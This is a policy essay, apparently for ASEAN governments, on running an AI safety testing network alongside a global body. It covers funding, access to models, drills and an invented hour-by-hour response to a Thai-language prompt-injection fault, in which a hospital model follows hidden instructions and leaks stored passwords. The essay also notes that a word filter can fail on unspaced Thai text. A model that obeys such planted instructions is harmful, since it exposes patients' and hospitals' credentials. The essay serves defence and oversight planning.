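No government should pay more than a fifth of the network's budget, and the largest contributor to the global body should not also be the largest contributor to the network. If the network cost $10 million a year, about as much as the American testing centre, no country could give more than $2 million. A reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the loss of two such contributors for two and a half years. Under this limit, Japan and China could both contribute, and neither could close the network by leaving.

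Access is harder to protect. In 2026 the US government showed that it can shut out foreign testers in several countries at once. So if the network and the global body each signed an agreement with an American developer, the second agreement would add little protection against losing access.

The network also needs access to models that does not depend on the developer's goodwill. It should pay for ordinary customer accounts and keep copies of models with public weights on its own computers. ASEAN governments could also buy an AI system only if the contract lets the network test it and requires the developer to keep each withdrawn version available to testers for 30 days. A small country might not get these terms alone, but 11 governments using a joint clause would have a better chance.

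### A Thai-language fault, hour by hour

Suppose a researcher in Bangkok finds a Thai version of the password fault. An American developer built the model, and a company in Singapore hosts it for hospitals across the region. The model almost always recognises the hidden instruction as an attack in English, but in Thai it follows the instruction about one time in five. Thai has no spaces between words, which can cause errors in a filter that looks for particular words. The researcher reports the fault at nine on Monday morning, which is Sunday evening in California.

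| Hour | What happens if everything works |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends the network a report, and an automatic copy goes to the global body |
| 1 | The duty officers confirm that the network leads, and it notifies the developer |
| 6 | Two testers each reproduce the fault. Together they get passwords in 41 of 200 attempts in Thai and 1 of 200 in English |
| 8 | The network warns all 11 governments directly and the rest of the world through the global body, advising users to cut the model's access to stored passwords |
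| 12 | Nine governments have confirmed that they are acting, and staff telephone the other two. Singapore asks the hosting company to keep its logs |
| 20 | The global body's testers, working separately, find the same weakness in Khmer |
| 26 | A clinic in Sydney with Thai patients confirms a case, so the global body takes over the lead |
| 34 | The developer gives both bodies a repaired version |
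| 50 | The network finds no failures in 1,000 attempts in Thai, but the global body finds 12 in 1,000 in Khmer |
| 66 | The developer supplies a second repair |
| 80 | Neither body finds a failure in 1,000 attempts in either language, and they cancel the warning |

At hour 50 the developer wants to cite the clean Thai result, but under the fifth rule the more cautious finding applies. Even the result at hour 80 does not prove safety. If testers see no failures in 1,000 attempts, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate for those tests is below 0.3%, but an attacker who can try thousands of times might still succeed.

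Now suppose a cyberattack has disabled the global body. By hour 4 it has not answered, so the network takes over its tasks. Southeast Asian governments still get their warning at hour 8. Other regions get it at hour 10, because the network's staff must work through a contact list they copy every week. When Sydney reports its case, the network keeps the lead.

The lack of a second laboratory is a bigger problem. Japan's AI safety institute would be an obvious standby, but a partnership to exchange information does not oblige anyone to test a model at short notice. The network would need a written agreement naming the staff and their access rights, and AFRINIC's collapse showed why this must be in place beforehand. An unprepared standby institute might not find the Khmer weakness until hour 44. Cambodian hospitals that ignored the first warning because they handle no Thai text would then be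 exposed for an extra day.

In the third run, the global body works but the developer refuses access. The refusal does not delay the first warning, because the researcher and the network can both reproduce the fault through customer accounts. If the developer closes those accounts, a hospital can let the testers use its own account. At hour 20, the global body finds the Khmer weakness, also through a customer account.

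Testers without access would not learn why the fault occurs, whether the developer's next model has it too, or who lost passwords before Monday. Singapore's authorities may be able to get logs from the hosting company, but that company may not have the right to open up the model for inspection. If Europeans use the model too, the EU AI Office could demand the developer's documents and might share them with Singapore under a confidentiality arrangement. Even if the developer quietly repairs its public version by hour 80, the warning stays for another 30 days, which gives developers who want customers back sooner a reason to cooperate.

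| Hours after the report (invented) | Everything works | Global body out of action | Developer refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in Southeast Asia | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Warning elsewhere | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Khmer weakness found | 20 | 44 | 20 |
| Warning cancelled | 80 | 104 | 800 |

An American government order would be a different kind of refusal. If it resembled the June 2026 order, the developer might switch the model off for all customers. That would end the danger from the fault but leave the hospitals without the service.

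### Drills, planted faults and a switched-off body

These times are useful only once someone has measured real ones to compare them with. An outside auditor should run the tests, because staff who design their own exercises tend to choose ones they can pass.

Four times a year, without notice, the auditor would send a realistic report to one of the two bodies, preferably at night or on a public holiday. The report would carry a code that staff check before anything reaches a hospital. The auditor would time how long a person in each of the 11 countries takes to respond, not counting automatic replies. A contact who answers 90% of the time has a 66% chance of passing all four drills, so a perfect year is weak evidence about any single country. If all 44 responses across the region came through, that would suggest an average failure rate below about 7%.

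Blind repeat evaluations would test the two bodies' judgement. In one in ten real tests, the second body would repeat the first body's work on the same version of the model without seeing the result. The auditor would also plant known faults in copies of a model with public weights, mix the faulty copies with clean ones, and send the whole set to both bodies.

Planted faults would let the network estimate the share of misses with a common cause (*b*), which nobody knows yet. Suppose that each body misses 20 of 100 planted faults. If both miss the same 11, *b* is about 0.5, and if they share only 4, it is close to zero. With only 100 faults, chance could put the estimate anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85, but with 1,000 the range narrows to roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, so the network should add old faults from real incidents.

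Once a year, one body would stop work for 48 hours while the other took over its tasks, using the second body's own passwords, contact lists and staff. The two would take turns. When the network stopped work, the global body would have to find someone who can grade answers in Thai. ASEAN and its neighbours already rehearse loans from their regional fund every year, so their finance ministries should not find the idea strange. A tabletop discussion would be cheaper, but it would not reveal practical problems such as an expired password.

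### What to measure

Cihon, Maas and Kemp recommend monitoring a scattered system of AI institutions to see whether it is organising itself or is simply inadequate. They would check whether the institutions' rules and decisions conflict, whether the institutions take steps to coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. The measures below apply this scheme, which covers the whole regime complex, to two bodies. The action levels are starting guesses that governments should revise after the first year.

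| Measure | How to count it | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to notice | Time from the first report to a person's reply in the slowest country | More than 12 hours in two drills running |
| Tests duplicated without purpose | Share of tests that repeat another's model version, language and method with no recorded reason | Above 20% |
| Conflicting findings | Share of blind repeats in which results differ by more than chance | Above 15%, or close to zero |
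| Tasks with no working substitute | Number of the six tasks that fail in the takeover exercise | More than two |
| Dangers found by one body only | Share of planted faults that the network catches and the global body misses | Below 2% over two years |

Even when nothing is wrong, the usual statistical test will flag about 5% of honest repeats as conflicts. If the conflict rate stays near zero over many repeats, the auditor should check whether one body has been copying the other.

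The table leaves out conflicts between ASEAN's own partnerships. Once a year, the network should list every test method and reporting duty that members have accepted from Japan, China, the global body or anyone else, and mark those that contradict each other. Two or three officials could do this in a few weeks. The list would show early whether the Japanese and Chinese tracks were diverging.

### When to merge, reform or close the network

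Most poor results call for reform. If notice is slow, the countries concerned need a second contact or a shared night desk. If many findings conflict, the laboratories should compare methods before blaming each other. If no one else can perform a task, it needs a standby agreement and another exercise within six months.

Merging the laboratories makes sense if the two bodies keep missing the same faults. At a *b* of 0.9, the network would lower the share of missed dangers only from 20% to 18%, which hardly justifies a separate laboratory. Before merging them, governments should check that the global body handled the region's languages in the takeover exercise. They should also keep the network's right to warn the public, even if the network becomes a regional office, because the WHO's Africa office proposed declaring an emergency in 2014 but could not do so itself.

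The network should close if it makes warnings slower or less honest. The auditor can test for delays by sending some practice reports through the network and others straight from national teams to the global body. If the network's route is slower two years in a row, despite one attempt at reform, the network is a harmful extra step. Political interference is harder to detect, but a warning that testers approved but that was never sent would be good evidence of it. Before the network closes, it would have to hand over its incident files and contacts, and the global body would have to pass an exercise in taking over the network's work while the network is switched off.

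Under ASEAN's usual practice, closing the network would need consensus, so a single government could keep it open even if it were useless. Its mandate should therefore expire after five years unless members renew it. If renewal also required consensus, one government could end the network while others still found it useful. Members who want to continue should be able to do so without the others, as the digital economy agreement already allows for its projects.
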